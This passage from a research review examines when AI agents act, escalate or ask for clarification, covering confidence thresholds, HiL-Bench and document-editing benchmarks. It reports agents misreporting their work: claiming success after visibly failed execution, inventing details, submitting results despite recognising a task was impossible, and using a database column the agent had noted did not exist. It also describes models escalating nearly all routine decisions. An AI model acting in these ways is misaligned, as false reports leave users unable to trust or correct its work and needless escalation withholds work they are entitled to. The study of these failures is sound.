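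The RiskEval prompt may also have encouraged models to answer. The scoring rule was followed by the instruction to "Provide your best answer in your own words" and state a confidence, which a model could reasonably read as a request to answer every question. The version that instructed models to use their confidence kept that sentence. By contrast, Kumaran and colleagues' warning in the second phase discouraged answering, and Zong and colleagues gave points for abstaining. Gemma's response to the paraphrased prompts shows that wording alone can determine whether a model barely responds to a threshold or follows it fairly closely. No study has yet run the same models on the same questions with all of these prompts, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from wording.

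The timing of the decision is another plausible cause. In the job experiment, a model decided before writing any code. In RiskEval, a model could work out an answer first and would then have to discard it to abstain. Researchers could test this by asking for the decision before the answer on half the questions.

The choice of confidence measure probably matters less, because the job experiment and RiskEval both used stated confidence but found very different degrees of consistency. Differences between the models are harder to rule out, since GPT-4o dates from 2024 and RiskEval included Gemini 3 Flash, from December 2025. None of the studies covers models from the second half of 2026.

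All of these decisions were also much simpler than those of an agent on a long task. The model had one question or one short job, and the prompt explicitly offered an alternative to attempting it. Barkan and colleagues asked coding agents for estimates after every tool call, but those agents couldn't act on a low estimate by stopping or asking for help. A direct test would let such an agent hand over the task at each step for a penalty, and vary the size of the penalty. It would also need some runs in which nobody asks for an estimate, because asking may itself prompt the agent to consider its chances.

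## The confidence at which different models hand a decision over

Two models that estimate the same chance of success can choose differently if one acts at 60% confidence and the other only at 90%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju compared these thresholds in eight models by telling each one how reliable its prediction was likely to be and recording whether it acted or escalated.

The tasks came from large records of human decisions. The models predicted whether a guest would keep or cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether crowd-workers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user would rate higher. The researchers tested two models from each of four families (Qwen3.5, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral). GPT-5-mini did not do the film task because of a content filter.

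### A prediction, then a decision

In the first turn, the language model reads a description, such as a $12,000 loan application with the applicant's credit score, debts and years of employment. It also reads a sentence, which the researchers call the signal, describing a pattern that a decision tree (a simple statistical model) found in the data. For example, the signal might be that lenders approved 91% of applications with a credit score above 700. The language model explains its reasoning in one sentence and makes a prediction. In the second turn, it sees its prediction and chooses whether to implement it or escalate the decision to a person.

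The basic version of the test doesn't mention costs, and the models do little or no reasoning before they answer. The researchers ran 250 cases for each condition (a group of cases that share a signal).

The signal is meant to replace the model's own estimate of its accuracy. If the model predicts approval for this applicant and accepts the 91% chance of being right that the signal implies, whether it hands the decision over should depend only on how much confidence it requires. A model that treats a stated 80% as 70% will appear to have a threshold 10 points higher than its real one, and the experiment can't distinguish that distrust from caution.

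### From an escalation curve to a threshold

Plotting the share of cases escalated against the accuracy in each condition gives an escalation curve. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fit a straight line to each model's points from all the datasets together,

$$e(p) = k - b\,p,$$

where $p$ is the accuracy, $e$ is the escalation rate, and $k$ and $b$ are the fitted intercept and slope. Setting $e$ to 50% gives the implicit threshold:

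$$p^* = \frac{k - 0.5}{b}.$$

Suppose a model escalates 90% of cases when its accuracy is 60%, 70% when its accuracy is 70%, 50% at 80% and 30% at 90%. These points lie on the line $e = 2.1 - 2p$, where $e$ is the escalation rate and $p$ is the accuracy. The model's implicit threshold is 80%, the accuracy at which it escalates half of cases.

The researchers then remove the signal and use the same curve in reverse. If the model now escalates a share $e_0$ of cases, its self-estimated accuracy is the accuracy at which it would have escalated that share with the signal:

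$$\hat p = \frac{k - e_0}{b}.$$

If the example model escalates 40% of cases without a signal, its self-estimated accuracy is $(2.1 - 0.4)/2$, or 85%, although it never states a confidence. If it gets 77% of those cases right, it counts as overconfident by 8 points.

### The eight thresholds

The last column of this table gives the cost ratio at which each threshold would be optimal, calculated from the formula $1 - c_l/c_w$ derived earlier.

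| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost ratio that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none |

Every model escalated less as accuracy rose, but some escalated far more than others. At 85% accuracy, GPT-5-mini would act on most cases and GPT-5-nano would escalate most of them. The prompt didn't say how bad a mistake would be, so no model's threshold for acting is wrong in itself. GPT-5-mini acted as if a wrong action were about twice as bad as an interruption, and GPT-5-nano as if it were about 11 times as bad.

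Someone who replaces one model with another from the same family could therefore get a very different number of questions. Size is no guide to the direction of the change. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini was much less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano. (With only four pairs, some of which also differ in design and generation, a modest effect of size could easily go unnoticed.)

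A threshold above 100% means that the fitted line stays above 50% across the whole possible range, so the model would escalate most cases even if the signal put its accuracy at 100%. The exact value isn't meaningful, because it comes from extending the line to impossible accuracies.

### What the straight line leaves out

An agent following the optimal rule would escalate every case below its threshold and none above it, so its escalation curve would be a step. A straight line can cross 50% at the same point as the step but represent very different behaviour. Suppose half of an agent's cases have a 60% chance of success and the other half have a 90% chance, with a penalty of 1 for asking and 4 for a wrong action.

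| Invented agent | Escalates at 60% | Escalates at 90% | Implicit threshold | Mean cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule | 100% | 0% | 75% | 0.70 |
| Nearly ignores accuracy | 52% | 48% | 75% | 0.99 |

Always asking and always acting both give a loss of 1 per case here, so the second agent gains almost nothing from a threshold that looks perfect. Anyone choosing a model needs the slope of its curve as well as the threshold. The plotted curves also rise in places where they should fall, and a single line does not show these rises.

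The threshold may also depend on the subject of the decision. The researchers separately tested six models on a fifth dataset, in which the models predicted whom people would want an autonomous car to save in an unavoidable accident. With the signal, Qwen3.5-9B had an average accuracy of 61% on these dilemmas, above its threshold of 56%, so it should have escalated fewer than half of them, but it escalated 68%. The six models escalated 68% to 98% of the dilemmas with the signal and 71% to 100% without it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju take this as a sign that the models recognised how uncertain such decisions are. The models may equally have escalated because the decisions were about who should die.

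### Self-estimates inferred from escalation

By the researchers' measure, the models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 4 Maverick and both Mistral models were overconfident in 75% to 92% of conditions, while Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5-mini were underconfident in most. Averaged over conditions, the models' estimates of their own accuracy ranged from 76% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Mixtral 8x7B. Their actual accuracy ranged only from 75% to 80%.

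GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate of 80% was close to its accuracy of 78%, but in individual conditions its self-estimate ranged from 38 points too low, on loans, to 27 points too high, on Wikipedia comments. These errors cancel out in the average, but they can still cause wrong decisions about when to escalate. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of success on one task and 70% on another, but estimates 60% and 90%. The true chances and the estimates both average 75%. If the agent escalates whenever its estimate is below 75%, it will wrongly escalate the first task and wrongly act on the second.

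All of these self-estimates assume that removing the signal changes only the model's estimate of its accuracy, but having the signal to cite as evidence may also make a model more or less willing to act, whatever percentage the signal gives. You et al. found that wording with no bearing on the best choice can greatly change how often models escalate. When asking was free, adding that the expert would reply after 0 seconds raised the rate of asking by 0.7 to 23.0 points in five of their seven models.

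Such a shift matters more when the slope is shallow. For the example model above, a 10-point change in the escalation rate moves the self-estimate by 5 points. If the slope were a quarter as steep, the same change would move it by 20 points. A shallow slope magnifies sampling error in the same way. With 250 cases, an escalation rate of 40% has a standard error of about 3 points, which becomes 1.5 points of self-estimated accuracy on the steep curve and 6 on the shallow one.

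GPT-5-mini's opposite errors have another possible explanation. If the conversion used one curve for all the datasets, extra caution about loans would appear as a low self-estimate on loans, even if the model judged its accuracy there perfectly. Asking the model directly for a probability in the same conversation would help separate extra caution from a low self-estimate, but the protocol doesn't include that question.

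Having the model judge its own prediction may also matter. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six open-weight models multiple-choice questions with an answer already placed in either the model's turn or the user's. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer was in the model's turn, depending on how they measured confidence. They tried all four options for each question, so the model would not have picked many of these answers itself.

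Such a bias would lower the implicit thresholds if it persisted when the signal was present, because models would act more readily on their own predictions. It would affect the self-estimates less if it were equally strong with and without the signal, since the two escalation rates would then shift together. If a stated accuracy weakens the bias, removing the signal would restore it and make the models look overconfident. A simple test would be to tell the models that the same predictions came from a colleague.

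### Stating the cost and allowing time to reason

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to move two of the models towards a threshold of 75%, which is optimal when a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating. They added a sentence to the second turn stating these relative costs. Separately, they turned on Qwen3.5-9B's extended reasoning and raised GPT-5-mini's reasoning setting from minimal to medium. They counted a decision as correct if the model escalated when the condition's accuracy was below 75% and acted when it was above.

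| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Signal only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Signal and cost | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Signal and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Signal, cost and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

For Qwen, cost framing and reasoning each did little alone but together added 16.8 points, probably because the model needed both the cost and the space to work out what followed from it. GPT-5-mini gained 11.1 points from cost framing alone and 8.5 from reasoning alone. The sum, 19.6, is close to the 22.4 it gained from both, so the two changes worked almost independently for this model. The claim in the paper's introduction that cost framing alone has no effect therefore holds only for Qwen. GPT-5-mini's lowest setting still allows some reasoning, which may be why cost framing alone helped it.

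GPT-5-mini responded to the penalty for a mistake, whereas Wang and colleagues found in RiskEval that penalties barely changed how often any model abstained. GPT-5-mini's prompt gave the chance of being right as well as the penalty, so the model had less to work out.

The two baselines are hard to interpret as failures, because no model could know that the researchers would mark its decisions against a threshold of 75% when the prompt hadn't mentioned any penalty. A model that always acted would also be marked correct on every case above 75%, without responding to risk at all. The score also treats all mistakes alike, although some carry a much larger penalty than others. Acting at 74% has an expected penalty of 1.04, barely more than the 1 for asking, while acting at 55% has an expected penalty of 1.80. The 87.1% could therefore correspond to a small or substantial loss, depending on which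 decisions were wrong. The runs with more reasoning also used only 50 cases per condition.

Reasoning alone made Qwen's predictions more accurate but also made it less willing to escalate, so its decisions were no better. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna. Half of its 15,000 questions had no definite answer, because they lacked necessary information or contained a contradiction or a false premise. Turning on reasoning raised accuracy on the other half by 7 to 18 points, but the share of unanswerable questions that the models declined fell by 9 to 24 points.

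The same study tested an instruction to assess the possible harm of a mistake before answering, with reasoning turned off. The overall score runs from 0 to 1 and deducts more for errors with worse consequences. The instruction raised this score by 0.14 for one model and 0.10 for another, but by about 0.01 or less for the other two. Lei and colleagues had each model estimate the harm itself, which is harder than using a stated ratio of 4, and they didn't report results for this instruction combined with reasoning. So the large joint effect in Qwen3.5-9B hasn't been closely replicated in the newer models.

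### Fine-tuning on the calculation

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model further on example responses, gave the best results. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on responses they wrote to a fixed template. Each response subtracts the accuracy given by the signal from 100% to get the error rate, multiplies that by the cost ratio $R$, and escalates if the result is above 1. With a signal of 91%, the error rate is 9%. The expected cost of acting is then 0.36 at a cost ratio of 4, so the model should act, and 1.8 at a ratio of 20, so it should escalate.

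They trained on bookings, loans and comments at cost ratios from 2 to 50, and kept the film data for testing. The trained model then made the right decision in 100% of cases on all four datasets, under three ways of wording the costs. (One combination scored 98.3%, which the researchers attribute to a case where acting and escalating cost exactly the same.)

This is an improvement over the untrained model, which was given the same numbers but often failed to use them. But the task doesn't test whether the model can tell if its prediction is right, because the correct decision follows entirely from two numbers in the prompt. The film results show that the procedure carries over to a new subject, but the film prompts still contained a percentage, so the results don't show that it would carry over to prompts without one.

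When the researchers removed the signal, the share of correct decisions fell to 84.7% on bookings and 84.0% on loans. The model followed its template and did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%.

A model needs very little knowledge to get even 84% of these decisions right. The six cost ratios have optimal thresholds of 50%, 75%, 87.5%, 90%, 95% and 98%. A model that always makes up a figure of 80% would act on every case at the two lowest ratios and escalate every case at the other four. It would often be right, because at extreme cost ratios the best choice is the same for most cases. At a ratio of 4, where the best choice depends on the case, the trained model got only 48% to 68% right. Always acting would have scored about the same, since the model's made-up figures would have led it to act on nearly every case at that ratio. The untrained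 model's 62.0% is in the same range, although it comes from a different mix of datasets.

The researchers could have tested for self-knowledge by comparing the invented figures with the outcomes. If the model invented higher figures for predictions that turned out to be right, its use of the template would reflect some information about its chances of being right. Nothing in the reported results suggests that it did.

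You and colleagues set a harder test, because they told their models the expert's accuracy and the costs but not the model's own chance of being right. They measured each model's confidence separately and fine-tuned three small models to consult the expert when that confidence made it worthwhile. On new questions, the average loss from wrong decisions fell from 0.100–0.129 points per question to 0.016–0.041. A model can therefore learn to decide better without being told its chance of being right.

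Some of that gain had little to do with weighing costs. The researchers' training method reduced Qwen3-4B's loss by 80%, but training with a single fixed waiting cost still reduced it by 51%. Training also made all three models' decisions less consistent across situations where consulting was worth exactly the same. The models You et al. trained seem to have learned to respond better to the prompts they saw without fully learning to weigh the costs.

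### Following a signal that carries no information

Models also respond to statements about confidence that are unrelated to their ability. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) let nine open-weight models reason about a question, then inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer" at the end of the reasoning. The model continued from there and chose whether to answer or call a tool. They tested both sentences on each question, with identical reasoning before them.

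In every combination of model and task, models called tools more often with the sentence of doubt than with the sentence of confidence, by a median of 20.6 percentage points. For two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the difference was 53 to 70 points. A median of 42% of the changed decisions moved towards the appropriate choice, which was to call a tool on questions the model failed alone and to answer those it could solve. That was only 2 points more than if the same number of changes had been made at random.

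A model that obeyed the sentence completely would score no better than random on this measure, because the sentence was the same for easy and hard questions. The design should therefore produce much of the poor aim in an obedient model. The experiment still shows that a model can respond strongly to a confidence signal while using almost no self-knowledge. The falling curves in *Act or Escalate?* have the same limitation, since a model could produce them just by obeying the percentage in the prompt.

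Saxena and Upadhyay found some self-knowledge in the models before inserting any sentences. In 17 of 18 combinations, the models called the tool more often on questions they would have failed alone, by a median of 5.6 points. This difference is much smaller than the effect of inserting one sentence.

### From single decisions to agent work

Each prediction about a booking or a loan is a separate decision with two possible answers. A confidence threshold that looks safe for one such decision can be too risky for a long task, where small risks add up over many steps. How much those risks matter depends on how many errors the agent can still repair, which a single prediction doesn't test.

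The marking also assumes that every case in a condition has the same chance of success. Among applicants with a credit score above 700, the chance of predicting a loan's outcome correctly may be well below the group's 91% if the applicant has heavy debts. A model that escalated for this reason would be showing the judgment an agent needs, but at a cost ratio of 4 the researchers would count its decision as wrong.

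Every escalation also counts as resolving the decision. That is reasonable for films, where the user knows which one they prefer, but a hotel manager, like the model, doesn't know whether a guest will cancel.

An agent in the middle of a coding task is rarely told that, say, 91% of similar changes worked. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju suggest that a tool could supply such a figure, and their results with a fine-tuned model show that even a 9-billion-parameter model can act correctly on a reliable one. Without a reliable figure, the agent has to detect on its own that something is wrong.

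## Whether agents ask at the points where failure is near certain

In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents notice when they lack information they need. They planted 1,131 gaps in 300 coding and database tasks and let agents ask a simulated person about them. They kept a task only if models without the missing answers passed it at most 5% of the time, so an agent that guesses will almost always fail. The share of gaps an agent asks about measures how often it asks when it needs to.

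### How an agent runs into a gap

Half of the tasks come from SWE-bench Pro and half from BIRD, a set of questions that an agent answers by writing a database query. Annotators edited each task to contain three to five gaps. In 42% of the gaps a necessary value is missing, in 36% the request has several valid readings, and in 22% two pieces of information contradict each other.

In one database task, the agent has to count "quick pit stops", but nothing it can read defines how short a quick stop is. The annotators stored the definition in a hidden list, along with a description of the gap and several questions someone might ask about it. An agent would typically discover the gap after looking through the database, when it needs a cutoff for its query. It can make one up or send a question to the simulated person, played by Llama 3.3 70B, which compares the question with the hidden list. If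 the question targets the gap, the agent receives the stored definition. Otherwise it receives only the words "irrelevant question".

According to Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the agents are told in their prompt that a knowledgeable person is available and that they should ask about anything they can't resolve from the files or database.

Most gaps become apparent only during the work. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 11% of the gaps when it had the request but could not open the database or its documentation. With full access, it asked about 61% of them.

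The 5% limit applies to whole tasks, so it doesn't prove that each gap is nearly impossible to guess. An agent with a 40% chance of guessing each of four gaps correctly would get all four right only 2.6% of the time. Reviewers separately rejected gaps with a conventional answer, such as three retries or port 8080, so the chance of guessing most of the remaining ones is presumably well below 40%.

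A task fails if any gap stays open, so asking only one question helps little. Suppose four questions raise the chance of success from 5% to 90%. Asking them is worthwhile if a failed task is more than $4/0.85$, or about 4.7, times as bad for the user as one question. A failed coding task is probably far worse than that, but the ratio of 4 in the earlier meeting example would be too low.

### Precision, recall and Ask-F1

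Trinh and colleagues measure asking in two ways. Question precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a planted gap, and gap recall is the share of gaps that the agent asks about successfully:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{questions that target a gap}}{\text{all questions}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{gaps resolved}}{\text{all gaps}}.$$

Their main score, Ask-F1, is the harmonic mean of the two:

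$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

If a task has five gaps and an agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions, its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%. The ordinary average would be 44%, but Ask-F1 is only

$$\frac{2 \times 0.08 \times 0.80}{0.08 + 0.80} \approx 14.5\%.$$

An agent can't get a high score by asking about everything, nor by asking one good question and guessing the rest.

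Ask-F1 does not account for how harmful a mistake is. An agent that asks only two questions, both on target, has a recall of 40%, a precision of 100% and an Ask-F1 of 57%. If each unresolved gap does $R$ times as much harm as a question, the total harm is $50 + R$ for the agent above and $2 + 3R$ for this one. The agent above therefore does less harm whenever $R$ is above 24, despite its far lower Ask-F1. Someone choosing an agent for work where mistakes are very harmful should look at recall first.

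### How often the models asked

In this table, an agent passes a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Model | Tasks | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Questions per task | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 1.0 | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 1.7 | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
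| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 6.6 | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 4.5 | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Coding | 67.3% | 2.0% | 1.5 | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Coding | 67.3% | 1.3% | 1.8 | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Coding | 84.7% | 5.3% | 2.7 | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 69.1% | 9.4% | 4.7 | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

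All four models could do most of the tasks when given full information, but on the coding tasks they left about two thirds or more of the information gaps unresolved. GPT-5.3-Codex asked an average of one question per database task, while these tasks had an average of four gaps, so it would have failed most of them even if every question had addressed a gap. Claude asked slightly more questions on coding tasks than on database tasks but resolved far fewer gaps, because about three quarters of its coding questions did not address one.

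The pass rates understate how well the models asked. An agent with an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps would resolve all four in only 14% of attempts, and in at least one of three attempts on 36% of tasks, which is close to Claude's 39.3% on the database tasks. Under the same independence assumption, GPT-5.4 would have passed less than 1%. It passed 17.3%, so it must have concentrated its questions on certain tasks or sometimes guessed correctly.

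The simulated person also lowers recall somewhat. In a check against human labels, it recognised 91% of valid questions, and 97% of the questions it accepted were valid. Correcting for both errors would raise Claude's recall on the database tasks only from 61% to about 65%. The simulated person's rules could lower it more. An agent that asks about three gaps in one question gets an answer to at most one, whereas a real colleague would probably answer all three. An agent that receives "irrelevant question" in reply to a sensible question may also conclude that asking is pointless.

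Trinh and colleagues suggest that models ask less effectively about code because they know general engineering practice well and fall back on common patterns, while it is easier to notice that a database task lacks a business definition. This would explain why Claude and Gemini had lower recall on coding tasks, but both GPT models had slightly higher recall on coding tasks than on database tasks.

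### Noticing a gap and carrying on

Trinh and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to classify how the models failed in more than 3,600 attempts, and they describe three patterns.

The GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs without noticing that they were missing information. When asked to find mentorship badges, GPT-5.4 dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. In another task, it wrote in its notes that the production database had no column called "economic_resilience", but used that column anyway to stand for "stable economic conditions". Wrong beliefs accounted for 76% to 89% of these models' reasoning failures on database tasks, and the pattern barely changed when the models had someone to ask.

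Claude sometimes noticed the problem and went ahead. In some database attempts, it reasoned that the task was impossible and then submitted an empty result. Trinh and colleagues report that in 45% of Claude's "alignment" failures, the model recognised that it was stuck and submitted anyway. (Alignment failures are those in which an agent pursued the wrong goal or invented something to finish the task.)

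This matters for escalation because an agent has to notice that it is stuck before it can ask for help on that basis. But the 45% comes from only 20 attempts, in runs where Claude had nobody to ask. When it could ask, the figure was 40%, or 8 of 20 attempts. The percentages for the other models work out to 12 of 34 for GPT-5.3-Codex, 11 of 35 for Gemini and 6 of 21 for GPT-5.4. The differences between models could easily be chance. In a manual review, Claude was the only model that explicitly called a task infeasible, which is stronger evidence that it behaved differently.

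On coding tasks, the reviewers found no such statements, but agents still submitted work after seeing evidence that it was wrong. GPT-5.3-Codex resubmitted the same kind of work several times after a prompt to reconsider. A user who receives such work may be unable to tell that the agent had seen signs of failure.

Gemini's questions were broad and imprecise, especially on database tasks, where nearly two thirds of them missed. With nobody to ask, it often explored the database without running the query it needed. When it could ask, failures to make the necessary call fell from 28 to 3, and failures from wrong tool inputs fell from 19 to 14. Trinh and colleagues say that its actions after asking were mostly incorrect, because wrong inputs rose from 38% to 82% of its tool failures. But that share rose because the other failures almost disappeared.

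The agent was not asked for its confidence in any of these runs. An agent that picks its own cut-off for a quick pit stop may not have noticed that the definition was missing, may have noticed and thought its guess was safe, or may have thought the guess would probably fail and still preferred not to interrupt anyone. These cases look the same unless the agent writes down its reasoning, and they call for different remedies. Researchers could separate them by having the agent rate its uncertainty about the request before each action, as in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*.

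HiL-Bench also covers only one reason for failing, because the gaps it plants are missing facts that a person can supply in a sentence. If an agent fails because it can't design a correct algorithm, the simulated person can't help, and asking about the algorithm lowers the agent's precision. An agent could learn to recognise missing facts very well without getting any better at recognising the limits of its own skill.

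### Training a model to ask

Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B with reinforcement learning, which reinforces the behaviour that earns a model more reward as it attempts tasks. Each question earned 0.3 points if it targeted a gap and lost 0.1 if it was irrelevant or repeated. At the end, the model also earned a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. It received no reward for solving the task.

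On a task with four gaps, finding a new one is worth 0.3 plus a quarter point at the end. If $q$ is the chance that a question will find one, asking pays when

$$0.55\,q > 0.1\,(1-q), \quad \text{that is, when} \quad q > 0.15.$$

The reward thus favours asking even when most questions would miss, but it still discourages indiscriminate asking. The agent that asked 50 questions in the earlier example would score −2.6 points, compared with 0 for never asking and 2.5 for asking exactly the five right questions.

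Trinh and colleagues trained separate models on 120 database tasks and 120 coding tasks and tested them on 30 new tasks of each kind. Precision, recall and the pass rate all rose on the kind of task each model had trained on, with smaller gains on the other kind. The gains appear only in a chart, but their exact sizes would be quite uncertain even if the paper gave figures, because a pass rate of 30% on 30 tasks has a standard error of about 8 points. The rise in the pass rate is encouraging because the reward didn't include it, so the models apparently used the answers they received.

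They conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it could not resolve, and not just habits specific to databases or code. The transfer supports this, but every task in both sets contained three to five planted gaps of the same three types, so the model could have learned that something is always missing and become better at guessing what annotators tend to remove. Testing the trained model on complete tasks would distinguish these explanations, because a model that detects real gaps should ask almost nothing when no information is missing.

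### Higher scores since April 2026

Models have improved much on this benchmark. GPT-5.5, which Trinh and colleagues added to their results, had a recall of 55% on coding tasks, where none of the original four models exceeded 36%. In October 2026, Scale Labs ranked Muse Wonder 1.0 first with a score of 79.7, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 with 66.9 and GPT-6 Astra with 65.3. If these scores are pass rates over both kinds of task, as in Scale Labs' earlier ranking, the comparable figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is 24.

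An agent needs every missing answer to pass a task. The leading model must therefore be resolving all the gaps in at least one of its three attempts on most tasks, unless it can guess answers that earlier models couldn't. So the claim that no frontier model comes close to its full-information performance is probably out of date. It is less clear how far this ability extends beyond the benchmark. Two hundred of the 300 tasks are public, and the experiment with Qwen suggests that training on 120 tasks of this type is enough to raise scores. Comparing the newer models' scores on the public and private tasks would show whether training on the public ones accounts for part of the improvement.

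### Asking about facts that matter

OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as filling routine gaps from context and asking when the answer could change the outcome. HiL-Bench can't test how agents handle routine gaps, because every gap it plants blocks the task. It measures how often agents ask when they would otherwise fail, but it can't directly measure how often they ask needlessly. Question precision measures this only partially, because it also counts relevant but badly worded questions as misses.

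In *From Questions to Decisions*, Zhou (2026) tested agents on planning tasks such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. A simulated operator held facts that were missing from the request and the records. Zhou used optimisation software to identify which facts would change the best plan, and added similarly worded facts that would not. Without the missing facts, the first plans of four frontier models were impossible to carry out on 58% to 98% of the 43 tasks, compared with 5% to 28% when the models had all the facts.

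The agents uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of those that didn't. Whether they uncovered a fact was therefore only weakly related to whether it mattered, in a setting where going ahead usually failed. But an agent often can't tell whether a fact matters before hearing it, so it would be unfair to expect it to uncover all the facts that matter and none of the others. For example, a driver's day off changes the schedule only if the best plan needed that driver on that day. A fairer comparison would be with an ideal planner that has the same incomplete information.

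Zhou also collected 79 sessions with 19 people. After an incorrect plan, their replies left out the correcting fact 43% of the time, compared with 7% for a simulated user that Zhou hadn't adjusted to behave like them. The simulated person in HiL-Bench gives the exact stored answer to any question it classifies as on target, so the benchmark probably overstates how much one question to a real colleague would help.

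In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and Denton (2026) remove details from long tasks and classify each removal by whether agents then always fail, sometimes fail or reliably succeed. Comparing how often an agent asks in each group would directly show whether it asks more when failure is more likely. Their published comparison instead divides the improvement in results by the number of questions. By that measure, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro did better than GPT-5.2, which asked far more often. But an agent can score well by asking only the most obvious question and leaving other failures in place. On SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.2 gained the most from asking and fully recovered its performance on the original tasks.

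### Asking on harder tasks in real use

Benchmarks can specify which questions an agent needs to ask, but they don't measure how often agents ask in ordinary work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted it more often on complex tasks, but that increase was smaller.

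Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude is somewhat calibrated about its own uncertainty, but warns that it may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions. The product's Plan Mode may also affect how often Claude asks. Complex tasks also usually involve more steps, so an agent could ask more often per task without becoming more likely to ask at any given step.

The reasons for stopping also cast doubt on using these figures as a measure of uncertainty, because an agent without a password has to ask for it however confident it is about everything else. A Claude model sorted the reasons into groups. It found that 35% of stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, 21% to gather diagnostic information or test results, 13% to clarify a vague or incomplete request, 12% to get missing credentials or access, and 11% to get approval.

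Anthropic relates asking to the complexity of the task, not to whether the agent would have failed without asking. Complexity is a proxy for the error rate, and using it can hide an agent's inability to tell which tasks of similar complexity it would fail. Suppose an agent would fail 5% of simple tasks and 40% of complex ones, and asks for help on 6% and 14% of them, choosing at random within each group. Asking more than doubles from simple to complex tasks, while the failure rate rises eightfold. With equal numbers of both kinds, the agent asks on 13% of the tasks it would fail and 9% of those it would complete, a difference that arises only because it recognises which tasks are complex.

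A task can also become much riskier without looking more complex. In HiL-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 91% of the database tasks when it had full information, but agents almost always failed when they lacked some of that information. An agent that decides whether to ask based on how complex a task looks might ask about as often in both cases.

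## Errors on long tasks that agents do not report

Suppose an agent updates a large spreadsheet overnight, changes one amount by mistake and reports that the job is done. It may not have noticed the mistake, in which case it overestimated its chance of having succeeded. Or it may have noticed the mistake and left it out of its report. Better estimates would not fix that, because the agent already knew about the error.

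As with the gaps in HiL-Bench, the two cases look the same unless the agent writes down its reasoning or the failure is too obvious to miss.

*Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) tests failures that are much more obvious than most errors on long tasks, because the model can see that the execution failed before it writes its answer. Yet 22.8% of the responses from six models claimed success, and 28.3% contained invented details. The false claims were concentrated in certain prompts. Three of the models claimed success in 85.0% of responses to forced-choice prompts, but almost never when the wording was neutral or merely urgent. The tasks also differed between types of prompt, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. Still, these three models usually admitted an obvious failure when nothing in the prompt discouraged it.

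### Damage to documents over 20 edits

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on DELEGATE-52, a benchmark of document editing in 52 professional fields. Every editing instruction comes with another that reverses it. In one example, a model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back in date order. A perfect editor would recover the original ledger, so any difference in content between the merged file and the original is damage.

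Each test chains ten of these round trips, or 20 edits. The score after $k$ edits is

$$\text{RS@}k = \text{sim}(s, \hat s_{k/2}),$$

where $s$ is the original document and $\hat s_{k/2}$ is the version that comes back after $k/2$ round trips. A separate program for each field compares the content. For recipes, ingredients and steps each make up 40% of the score and tips make up 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score sharply, while rewriting it as 0.2 kg makes no difference.

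| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Runs in which a round trip lost 10 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

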